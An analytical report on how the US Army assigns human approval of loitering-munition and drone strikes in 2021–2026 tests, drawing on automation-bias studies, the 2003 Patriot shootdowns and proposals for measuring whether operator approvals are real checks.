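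The Army may already have the data to measure these delays. Its test command told DefenseScoop that evaluators at Capstone 6 combined soldiers' comments with records taken directly from the network. If those records include the time of each detection and each order to fire, analysts could compare attacks with the jammers on and off and count the reports that never arrived. In August 2026 the command said it was still working on its NGC2 results and had none to share.

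## Who decides when the launched drone is itself the weapon?

The operator of a loitering munition can make the last decision, because the drone carries its own sensor and warhead and needs no gun crew. The operator might approve the attack before launch, while the drone circles or during its final dive. The Army has published who operated the weapon in some of its 2026 tests, but not when anyone approved a strike, what that person saw or how late they could still call it off.

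A loitering munition needs no gun crew, which removes a delay but also a check, because a howitzer crew can at least refuse coordinates that fall on friendly troops. Nobody besides the operator needs to handle the order, so a mistake may not be caught before the weapon strikes. But the operator can get a view from the weapon itself, which an ordinary shell cannot provide.

The Army sometimes uses separate drones for scouting and striking. At Capstone 6 in July 2026, two launched drones scouted for a third, which struck. The third drone's sensor could still provide another look at the target before the attack.

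### Before launch, while circling or in the dive

Suppose a scout reports a missile launcher in a quarry 80 kilometres away, and a helicopter crew fires an ALTIUS-700M, a larger relative of the ALTIUS-600M. The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) cites the maker's figures of a range of up to 160 kilometres and a flight time of 75 minutes. At the speed these figures imply, the drone would reach the quarry in about 38 minutes and could then circle for about 37 more.

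An operator who approves the attack before launch knows only what the scout reported. By the time the drone arrives, the launcher may have left and quarry workers may have taken its place. Software could require the drone to recognise a launcher before diving, which would protect the workers if the launcher had gone, but not if they were standing beside one. The advantage of early approval is that the attack could continue even if the operator's radio were jammed. But an operator who has lost the link cannot call the drone back to correct a mistake.

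If the operator waits until the drone is circling to decide, its camera can show whether the launcher is still there. The operator can then wait for the workers to leave, choose another target or abandon the attack. This is the best moment for a careful decision, but waiting requires a working link and gives the enemy longer to notice the drone. If the drone cannot land for reuse, abandoning the attack still means losing the weapon, which may tempt an operator to accept a doubtful target as the battery or fuel runs low.

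As the drone dives, the operator sees the target in more detail but less of the ground around it. A drone that starts one kilometre away and dives at 50 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds, and it may be too close to turn away in the last few. Hills can also block its radio signal as it descends. By this stage the operator can usually only veto the strike, since the drone will hit unless somebody intervenes. An operator who had given no earlier approval would therefore be "on the loop" (able to stop the strike) rather than "in the loop" (required to approve it).

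An operator can use more than one of these moments, for example by approving the launcher as a target before the drone is launched, checking it from above and watching the dive. The drone's response to a lost link then becomes very important. The drone could carry on, keep circling or break off, and the Army has not said which its munition would do.

### Two hits and a cancelled strike at EDGE21

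The Army had used loitering munitions in this way at EDGE21, its May 2021 aviation experiment in Utah. In the scenario, helicopters were to land troops on an enemy-held Pacific island, so the Army attacked the air defences first. A reconnaissance jet called Artemis found a radar, a command bunker and a stand-in for the Pantsir, a Russian short-range air-defence system. A Gray Eagle then released ALTIUS-600s, which refined the coordinates. Two winged munitions destroyed the radar and the bunker, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Shows Off Future Warfare At The EDGE*.

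Army Times instead reports that a larger drone, launched by a Gray Eagle, supplied the refined coordinates. But the same article says this drone carried a communications system at EDGE21 and would receive a radar later. Aviation Week also describes the larger drone as a relay, so its account of the ALTIUS drones is more convincing.

The munition was classified, but its name gives a clue about the operator's role. *Secretive Army Suicide Drone Smashed Mock Air Defenses During Advanced War Games* reports that the Army confirmed to The War Zone that it was the Joint Man-in-the-Loop Loitering Munition. With man-in-the-loop control, an operator watches through the drone's camera until impact and can correct its aim or steer it away if bystanders appear. None of the three accounts identifies the operator or explains whether a commander had to clear the attack first.

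The third munition, intended for the Pantsir, could show whether the Army was able to stop an attack in flight, but the accounts conflict. Aviation Week reports that a timing problem prevented its launch. Army Times describes all three as deployed and gives Rugen's explanation that the third would not have struck at the same time as the others, so the Army called off its mission to save an expensive weapon. The War Zone, citing Defense News, adds that the Army recovered it, but Rugen's explanation in the Defense News report that Army Times carried does not mention a recovery.

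The Army called off the attack because of timing, not because an operator doubted the target. If the munition was already in the air, the Army cancelled the attack after launch and got the weapon back, which no gun crew can do with a shell. If it never left the launcher, the Army only decided not to fire.

EDGE21 also showed that control of a drone can pass to someone nearer the target. After landing, First Lieutenant Frankie Whalen of the 82nd Airborne Division took over an ALTIUS-600 with a tablet and looked for an ambush in his squad's blind spots. He had first seen the technology less than two weeks earlier, and he told Aviation Week that it "could be more user-friendly". This drone was only a scout, but if it had carried a warhead, Whalen would also have needed to know what the previous operator had approved and whether the drone would attack without his order.

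### The ALTIUS-700 becomes an Army weapon

The ALTIUS-700 can carry sensors, jammers or relays, and the 700M carries a warhead of up to 33 pounds (15 kilograms), more than four times the usual payload of the smaller 600M. Anduril compares the 700M's warhead to a Hellfire's. The company reported direct hits in all six missions of a September 2023 test at Dugway, three with live warheads and three with inert drones.

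Anduril told The War Zone that a person keeps the important decisions, including the order to strike once the target has been identified. The drone's software then carries out the final phase. The person therefore approves the strike while the drone is in flight, before it dives. This matches the company's account of EDGE23, in which a soldier marked a missile site as hostile and authorised a strike. But Anduril also advertised the operator's control over "terminal execution". The two statements are compatible if the software steers while the operator can still intervene, though the company did not say whether it works this way.

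The Army bases its Long-Range Precision Munition (LRPM) on the 700M. *RESPONSIBLE SPEED* (Lawson, Losole and Smith, 2025) reports that in December 2024 the Army settled on Anduril's airframe with an Army warhead, a jointly developed seeker and software for several simultaneous attacks. Anduril's description of its own drone may not fully apply to the Army's weapon, because the software that finds and attacks the target is partly different.

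The Army lists a range of more than 290 kilometres, nearly twice Anduril's figure for the 700M. *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence* (Roaten, 2026) reports a flight in Morocco with a 250-kilometre loitering pattern, which supports the higher figure. At the speed implied by Anduril's figures, that flight would have taken almost two hours. An approval given before such a flight could be badly out of date by the time of the strike.

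### Who operated it in 2026

| Test | Who launched the drone | Who controlled it afterwards | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuma, March | Army development aviators in an Apache | Not stated | Successful launches, no strike reported |
| Morocco, May | Programme staff on the ground | Soldiers, in the final phase | Two simultaneous strikes, then three |
| Capstone 6, July | A Black Hawk crew | Contractors and programme staff, according to the plan | Target hit |

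*U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground hosts Concept Focused Warfighting Experiment* (Schauer, 2026) reports that the Apache launched an ALTIUS-700 at Yuma both from a hover and while moving. A rocket pushed the drone to flying speed, so the helicopter did not have to supply that speed. A crew could then hover behind a hill while the drone flew on, but the crew would depend on the drone or the network to know about the target.

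The aviators came from an Army technology development directorate, according to an Anduril press release in Joint Forces News' *US Army AH-64E Apache Anduril Altius 700 Launch* (2026). Soldiers from the 1st Armored Division took part in the wider experiment, but neither account describes them as aboard the Apache. Nobody reported a strike, so the test provides evidence about launching the drone but not about approving an attack.

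The Morocco tests involved soldiers more directly. Ames (2026) writes in *The U.S. Army's PAE Fires Demonstrates Autonomy and One-to-Many Control with LRPM* that an "operational Army user" employed five munitions, two on 2 May and three on 4 May. Roaten adds that programme staff launched the munitions and soldiers took over for the terminal phase. The soldiers therefore controlled the weapon when a last-minute change would have mattered most.

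A soldier who took over for the terminal phase might have looked at the target and ordered the strike, watched a strike that staff had already approved, or steered the munition by hand. The organisers presumably knew about the targets on the test range, so programme staff may have made the main decision before launch. Neither Ames nor Roaten reports whether a soldier could break off an attack or ever tried to.

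Soldiers were to have a smaller part in Capstone 6. The programme's manager told Roaten in May that, apart from the pilot, only contractors and programme staff would carry out the live fire, because new technology involved risk. The 4th Infantry Division kept manufacturers' staff away from its scouts' drones at the same exercise, so having contractors fire the munition would have been an exception. It is unclear from the later accounts whether the organisers kept to this plan.

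Even the pilot may not have been typical. The U.S. Army says the team that tested the Black Hawk's launch equipment in June included experimental test pilots, but it does not identify the July crew. If specialists handled the whole July shot, it showed that the equipment worked but showed little about how an ordinary helicopter crew would divide the decisions while also flying and watching for threats.

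Anduril's video labels the drone only as an ALTIUS-700. The Aviationist's *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril’s Altius-700* (2026) concludes that it was probably the armed 700M, because the drone hits what looks like an armoured vehicle and the Army had announced that version beforehand. The inference is sensible, but the Army has not identified every drone it launched at the event.

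### Several strikes at the same moment

Simultaneous strikes make it harder to choose when the operator should approve an attack. Hitting an air-defence unit's radar and launcher at once makes sense, because a crew that sees its radar explode may drive the launcher away. But an operator cannot watch several dives as closely as one. If three drones dive for the same 20 seconds and the operator divides that time evenly, each gets less than seven seconds, so any careful check has to happen before the dives begin.

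An operator could approve the targets one by one while the drones circle, then give all the drones a single order to attack. Software could adjust their routes so that they arrive together. If one target looked doubtful, the operator would have to either delay all the strikes or leave out the drone assigned to that target and lose some of the surprise. The Army made the second choice at EDGE21, when it cancelled the late strike and let the others go ahead.

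Ames reports that the Morocco tests demonstrated "one-to-many control in-flight", which means one operator could control several munitions. The user praised the weapon as accurate and reliable, but Ames does not mention separate approvals for each target. Several munitions may have attacked the same target, in which case the user had only one target to judge.

A Pentagon demonstration in Florida four months earlier raised the same question with smaller drones. On 8 January 2026, a small group of troops at Camp Blanding launched four first-person-view drones, which an operator normally flies by watching video from the drone's camera. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that one drone acted as leader and guided the other three towards inflatable tanks. Special operations troops, Marines and Air Force explosives specialists took part.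 The event was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project on fighting with and against artificial intelligence, not part of Project Convergence.

An official said that one operator "commanded" three different types of armed drone, which struck almost simultaneously. The operator may have authorised each strike separately or given one order for the whole group. When DefenseScoop asked, the official did not say whether or how the drones had used artificial intelligence. One mistaken approval could have produced several mistaken strikes if the other drones took their targets from a lead drone, whereas separate targets and approvals would have given the operator a chance to stop a single bad strike.

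### What did the drone do by itself?

The Army's label for the LRPM doesn't make clear who approves its attacks. Ames calls the munition "semi-autonomous (optionally human-on-the-loop)". This could mean that an operator normally approves each attack but can loosen control by letting the munition proceed unless someone stops it. It could also mean that the munition normally attacks a target chosen earlier, with nobody watching, and an operator can tighten control by choosing to supervise.

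The wording slightly favours the second meaning, because under the Pentagon's directive a semi-autonomous weapon can attack a target that an operator selected before launch. But the Army may let units use the weapon in both ways. In the Morocco tests, soldiers took over for the final phase, so there was some human involvement after launch.

Ballew is no clearer about Capstone 6. In a demonstration separate from the one with two scouts, a crewed aircraft fired an LRPM that "independently identified" and destroyed a high-priority threat. "Independently" could mean without help from scout drones, which would make sense as a contrast with the first demonstration. It could also mean that the munition recognised a target whose location and type an operator had already approved, or that it selected the target itself. Ballew does not describe an approval step, but that is only weak evidence that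 there was none.

A simple trial could distinguish between these possibilities. The Army could approve an attack on one of two similar vehicles, move both after launch, and see which one the munition attacked and whether it prompted the operator first. The Army could also publish the times of the launch, the approval and the dive, which would show how old the approval was when the dive began without revealing how the seeker works.

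The Army again used the word "autonomous" for a live-fire demonstration at Grafenwoehr, Germany, on 12 November 2026. One drone dropped smoke on a target, then a launcher on an uncrewed ground vehicle sent up other drones, which struck autonomously, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026). The Army's Armaments Center ran the event, but the article does not identify who chose the target, who authorised the strike or whether anyone could stop the drones after launch. The smoke may have marked a target someone had already chosen, or it may have had another purpose, such as hiding the attacking drones.

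Soldiers from the 173rd Airborne Brigade carried out a separate strike that day with a first-person-view drone. A pilot with a working link can turn such a drone away until shortly before impact. Here too, the article does not mention who approved the attack, so the pilot may have made that decision or carried out someone else's.

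## Can a soldier judge a target properly in seconds?

A few seconds can be enough for a soldier with a clear picture of a vehicle to check that it is what the software says it is. Working out from scratch whether an attack is lawful takes longer, so somebody has to settle most of that question beforehand. Experiments on how readily people accept a machine's advice have produced conflicting results. The Army has not published how often operators at Project Convergence refused a target.

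### Murray's argument about speed

According to AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*, General Murray warned on 22 April 2021 that commanders would lose the time to consult a lawyer at the map, and that some attacks would be too fast for one person to consider each target separately. He was speaking at a conference that Army Futures Command held with West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war.

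Murray's example was a swarm of 100 drones, some armed and others there to search, jam or control the rest. Asia Times quotes him as saying that once the swarm was three kilometres away, nobody would have 30 seconds to stand around a map. He doubted that anyone could make 100 separate decisions in the time left. His rule that a human must take part in the decision covered only lethal attacks on people.

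Murray was asking for a debate, not announcing a new rule, and he said the Army would still be bound by whatever policy lawmakers set. According to Breaking Defense, neither he nor the speakers who followed him had a replacement for the lawyer at the map.

#### One second per drone

Murray gave a distance of three kilometres but no speed. At 30 metres per second, slightly faster than an ALTIUS-600's listed top speed, the drones would cover that distance in 100 seconds. One operator facing 100 drones would have one second for each. During a 30-second discussion, the drones would come 900 metres closer, leaving 0.7 seconds for each.

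The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Time available | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drones detected at 3 km, one operator | 100 seconds | 1 second |
| The same, but the drones must be stopped 600 metres away | 80 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Radar detects them at 9 km | 300 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Ten operators share them equally | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| One operator approves them in five groups of 20 | 100 seconds | 20 seconds per group |

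Ten operators would help only if something stopped them from choosing the same drones. Approving targets in groups gives the operator more time but means accepting that everything in a group is hostile.

The guns may also be slower than the operator. If a gun needs five seconds to shoot down each drone, it can stop 20 before the rest arrive, and the operator has five seconds to choose each target while the gun fires at the previous one. The operator is limited to one second per target only if the defenders have enough guns to attack all 100 drones. Murray's argument is therefore strongest for a well-armed base.

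### Why defence against drones is different

A drone has no crew, so shooting down the wrong one usually destroys only a machine. The attacker also sets the deadline: if the defender hesitates, the drones arrive and may kill people. A gunner targeting a parked missile launcher often has time to look again, though waiting may mean losing the chance to hit it, and the launcher may fire.

The Army already accepted automatic fire in defence. One of Murray's examples was C-RAM, a gun system that protects bases against rockets and mortar rounds. It fires when its radar detects one, stops if the radar picture shows a conflict, and resumes when the conflict clears. A human could not approve each shot in the few seconds a mortar round is in the air. Instead, somebody decides beforehand to switch the system on. The base is also a small area, and its commander can control what flies over it.

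Two months before Murray spoke, Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office said the military had no authority to take the human out of the loop, even against drones, according to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*. This seemed to contradict Murray, but Pelini required only that a person authorise the engagement "at some point" in the decision cycle. An officer could meet that condition by switching on an automatic gun, so the two men may have been describing the same practice.

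Very little of this reasoning applies to the targets in the Yuma desert. The rocket launchers, command vehicles and armoured transports there weren't flying at the operator, and they represented equipment with people inside, so by Murray's distinction a human must make the decision.

Murray's line also works only if someone knows whether a target is crewed. If software labels a crewed aircraft as a missile, a rule that lets it fire at missiles without approval will let it fire at the aircraft. Army Patriot batteries twice mistook crewed aircraft for missiles in 2003.

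### When friendly drones report too many targets

An operator who directs friendly drones can also run short of time, because each new sensor produces more targets to judge. Suppose seven drones, the best-supported number for one operator, each report a possible target once a minute. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each report can clear three a minute, so the queue grows by four a minute. After 10 minutes, 40 reports are waiting, and the newest will wait more than 13 minutes. That is most of the old 20-minute delay, even if the network delivered the report in seconds.

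To keep up, the operator would have to make a decision every 8.6 seconds without a break. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to run its targeting with about 20 people. Army leaders hoped such software would allow a much faster pace, with units making 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss.

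At that rate, one person would have to make a decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds, which is much more reasonable. But a targeting cell also needs people to study images and match weapons to targets. If only two of the 20 had authority to approve attacks, each would have 7.2 seconds per decision.

Unlike someone defending a base against an incoming swarm, this operator can let the queue grow, though some targets will be missed. A commander can reduce the number missed by adding approvers, ranking the reports or telling the drones to report only launchers. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker reason to remove the human here than in base defence. But an operator under pressure to clear the queue may approve reports without looking at them.

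US forces now work at a similar pace in war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that every US combatant command had licences for the Maven system by early 2026. They quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, who said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Cooper did not say how long the human decision took.

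### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's advice instead of checking it. An operator might approve an attack on a fuel lorry because the software labels it a launcher, or overlook a real launcher because the software didn't flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Better software can make automation bias worse. Earlier research found that people made more errors from automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose software mislabels 10 targets in 1,000 and a wary operator catches five. An improved version mislabels only one, but the operator has stopped checking and misses it. Mistaken attacks fall from five to one, but if an enemy's decoys or a new landscape make the improved software fail more often,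 the operator will no longer be checking for those errors.

#### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the closest test to a quick target check. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

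In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. The paper's percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly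 and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected its advice.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that their adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). That is sensible, and it suggests that soldiers should know the test record of the software advising them.

Military training may not be why the cadets did better. They were better at the task from the start, scoring 77% during practice, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. They also took the test three years later than the public, when people had more experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove training was the cause.

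The test may also make people look more careful than they would be in the field, because everyone had to give an answer before seeing the advice. Forming an independent opinion is harder after seeing the machine's answer, and in the 40-kilometre shot at Yuma, software had already labelled the target when operators approved the attack.

#### Israeli personnel approving strikes

A larger study used a copy of a real military targeting system. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces its summary, which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than from human intelligence officers, particularly if the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage.

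Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. But it does not show that they would catch the machine's mistakes. Someone who approved 80% of a machine's wrong targets and 90% of a human's would still count as more sceptical of the machine. People who know researchers are studying their decisions may also take more care than they would at the end of a long shift.

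#### A robot that gave random advice

An earlier experiment found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight images in a row for 0.65 seconds each, with each image marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then made a final choice and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

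When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time. They were right in 72.1% of trials at first, but in 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Those who changed their identification had been less confident from the start than those who kept it.

Participants could think for as long as they liked once the image reappeared, but they had nothing left to check, so a longer deadline would not have helped them. The cadets, by contrast, could compare the aircraft with a guide. The two tests differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, and Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting. Still, their result suggests that having evidence to examine matters at least as much to a soldier as having time, so five seconds with a live picture may be better than a minute with a map symbol.

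### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Breaking Defense and Asia Times attribute the deaths to batteries in automated mode. That explanation fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado, because British investigators found that the Patriot crew that launched the missile at the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

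#### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the radio challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

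The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one of the codes that might have identified the aircraft another way. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture.

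The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A human did make the decision to fire, and had 60 times as long as Murray's swarm would allow for each drone, but the crew had little information besides the computer's label.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept the launchers from firing. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the service, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed.

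Radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, making a launcher ready allowed it to fire, and one launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In Hawley's account, the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do in that mode. The order functioned as approval even though the officer had not decided to attack anything. The same thing could happen with any screen on which one click both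 accepts a recommendation and sends it to a gun.

#### Rare errors among many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly destroyed them all. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but did not suit airspace with so many friendly flights and so few enemy missiles.

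Two of the 11 Patriot engagements that Hawley counts, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Across 41,000 sorties, those two mistakes amount to only one in 20,500. As with target-recognition software, a low error rate can still mean that many alerts are false when real targets are rare.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agreed that crews had trusted the machine too much, but did not think adding a person would be enough. People are bad at watching a system that almost never requires them to act. A general described the job to Hawley's organisation as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, then a minute of panic. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's labels, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

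### Is a quick approval meaningful?

Approval is easiest to defend as a real check when the soldier has already been watching the target. A drone operator who has followed a launcher for ten minutes may need only two seconds to approve it as a target, because the decision draws on everything the operator has already seen. Even a soldier new to the scene can notice that a supposed tank has a trailer and a row of windows. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received, and at Yuma, operators sometimes sent a drone to check a target before approving it.

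That case weakens when software has chosen the target, the picture and the weapon before the soldier sees anything. The soldier can refuse to strike the launcher on the screen but cannot easily tell what the software left out, such as an earlier image showing a family beside it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that such recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. They also criticize officials for paying little attention to these systems on the assumption that a system which only advises leaves human judgment intact.

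Hawley saw something similar in air defence, where officials said they had kept "positive human control" even when this meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. He concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Shereshevsky counters that scholars often assume, without testing it, that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets. The Israeli experiments justify caution about that assumption, but the Tornado case shows that even a trained crew can rubber-stamp a target in a real war.

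Shereshevsky has a different worry, which would remain even if every approval were correct. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that produces 50 a day. A soldier who has seconds to decide might check only whether a target is lawful, and perhaps nobody would consider whether it is worth attacking.

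A commander can avoid some of these problems by making the difficult judgments before the battle. The commander and a lawyer might allow attacks on missile launchers in one valley, until noon, if no building stands within 500 metres. The soldier then only has to confirm that there is a launcher and no building nearby, which a soldier with a good picture can do in seconds. Commanders would still have the discussion around the map that Murray expected them to lose, but they would have it the day before.

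Decisions made in advance can still be bad. The computer that misclassified the Tornado was applying criteria that people had written beforehand, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. Conditions can also change after the commander sets the rules. If refugees enter the valley at ten, someone has to notice and suspend the permission.

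Israel's Lavender system, which suggested people as targets in Gaza, shows how much can depend on these earlier choices. Early reports said operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders would accept. If that is right, giving each operator another minute might have changed less than requiring a higher level of confidence.

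For crewed targets, the best arrangement probably combines narrow rules set in advance, a picture for the soldier to check against them, and a way to pass doubtful cases to someone with more time. The soldier can then quickly judge whether the target fits the rules, but without the rules or the picture, the approval is close to a formality.

### How the Army could find out

Refusal rates alone would not show whether operators were checking. Suppose two operators each judge 200 reports, including 20 false targets that the organisers have planted, and each refuses 27. One refuses 18 of the false targets and nine of the real ones. The other refuses three false targets and 24 real ones, which is about what random clicking would produce, so only the first operator's checks offer any protection.

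The planted targets would have to fool the software, or the operators would never see them. They could include decoys, lorries of the right shape and real launchers parked beside a marked clinic. The launchers would test whether soldiers apply the commander's rules as well as recognise vehicles. The Army could combine these targets with other measurements:

| Measurement | Sign of a real check | Sign of a formality |
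|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Doubtful targets take longer than clear ones | All targets take about the same time |
| Use of evidence | Operators open the image or video before deciding | Operators approve from the map symbol |
| Twice as many reports | More reports wait or go to someone else | Operators speed up and approve more false targets |
| Software's label hidden at first | Operators reach similar decisions | Operators refuse many more false targets |

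A short decision time alone doesn't show whether the operator judged the target properly, because the operator may already have been watching it for ten minutes. The timing data should therefore include when the operator first saw the target as well as when approval was requested.

The organisers could test whether commanders had made good judgments in advance by changing the situation after the commander set the rules, for example by moving simulated civilians into the valley. They could then time how long someone took to suspend the attacks, and count the approvals given in the meantime.

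Such a trial would need many false targets. If operators caught all 20 false targets, the true rate of mistaken approvals could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 false targets with no mistakes. That many would be hard to arrange in a desert, but the Army could present most of them in a simulation on the operators' normal screens. It could then use the live exercise to check that soldiers behave the same way when they are hot, tired and under attack.
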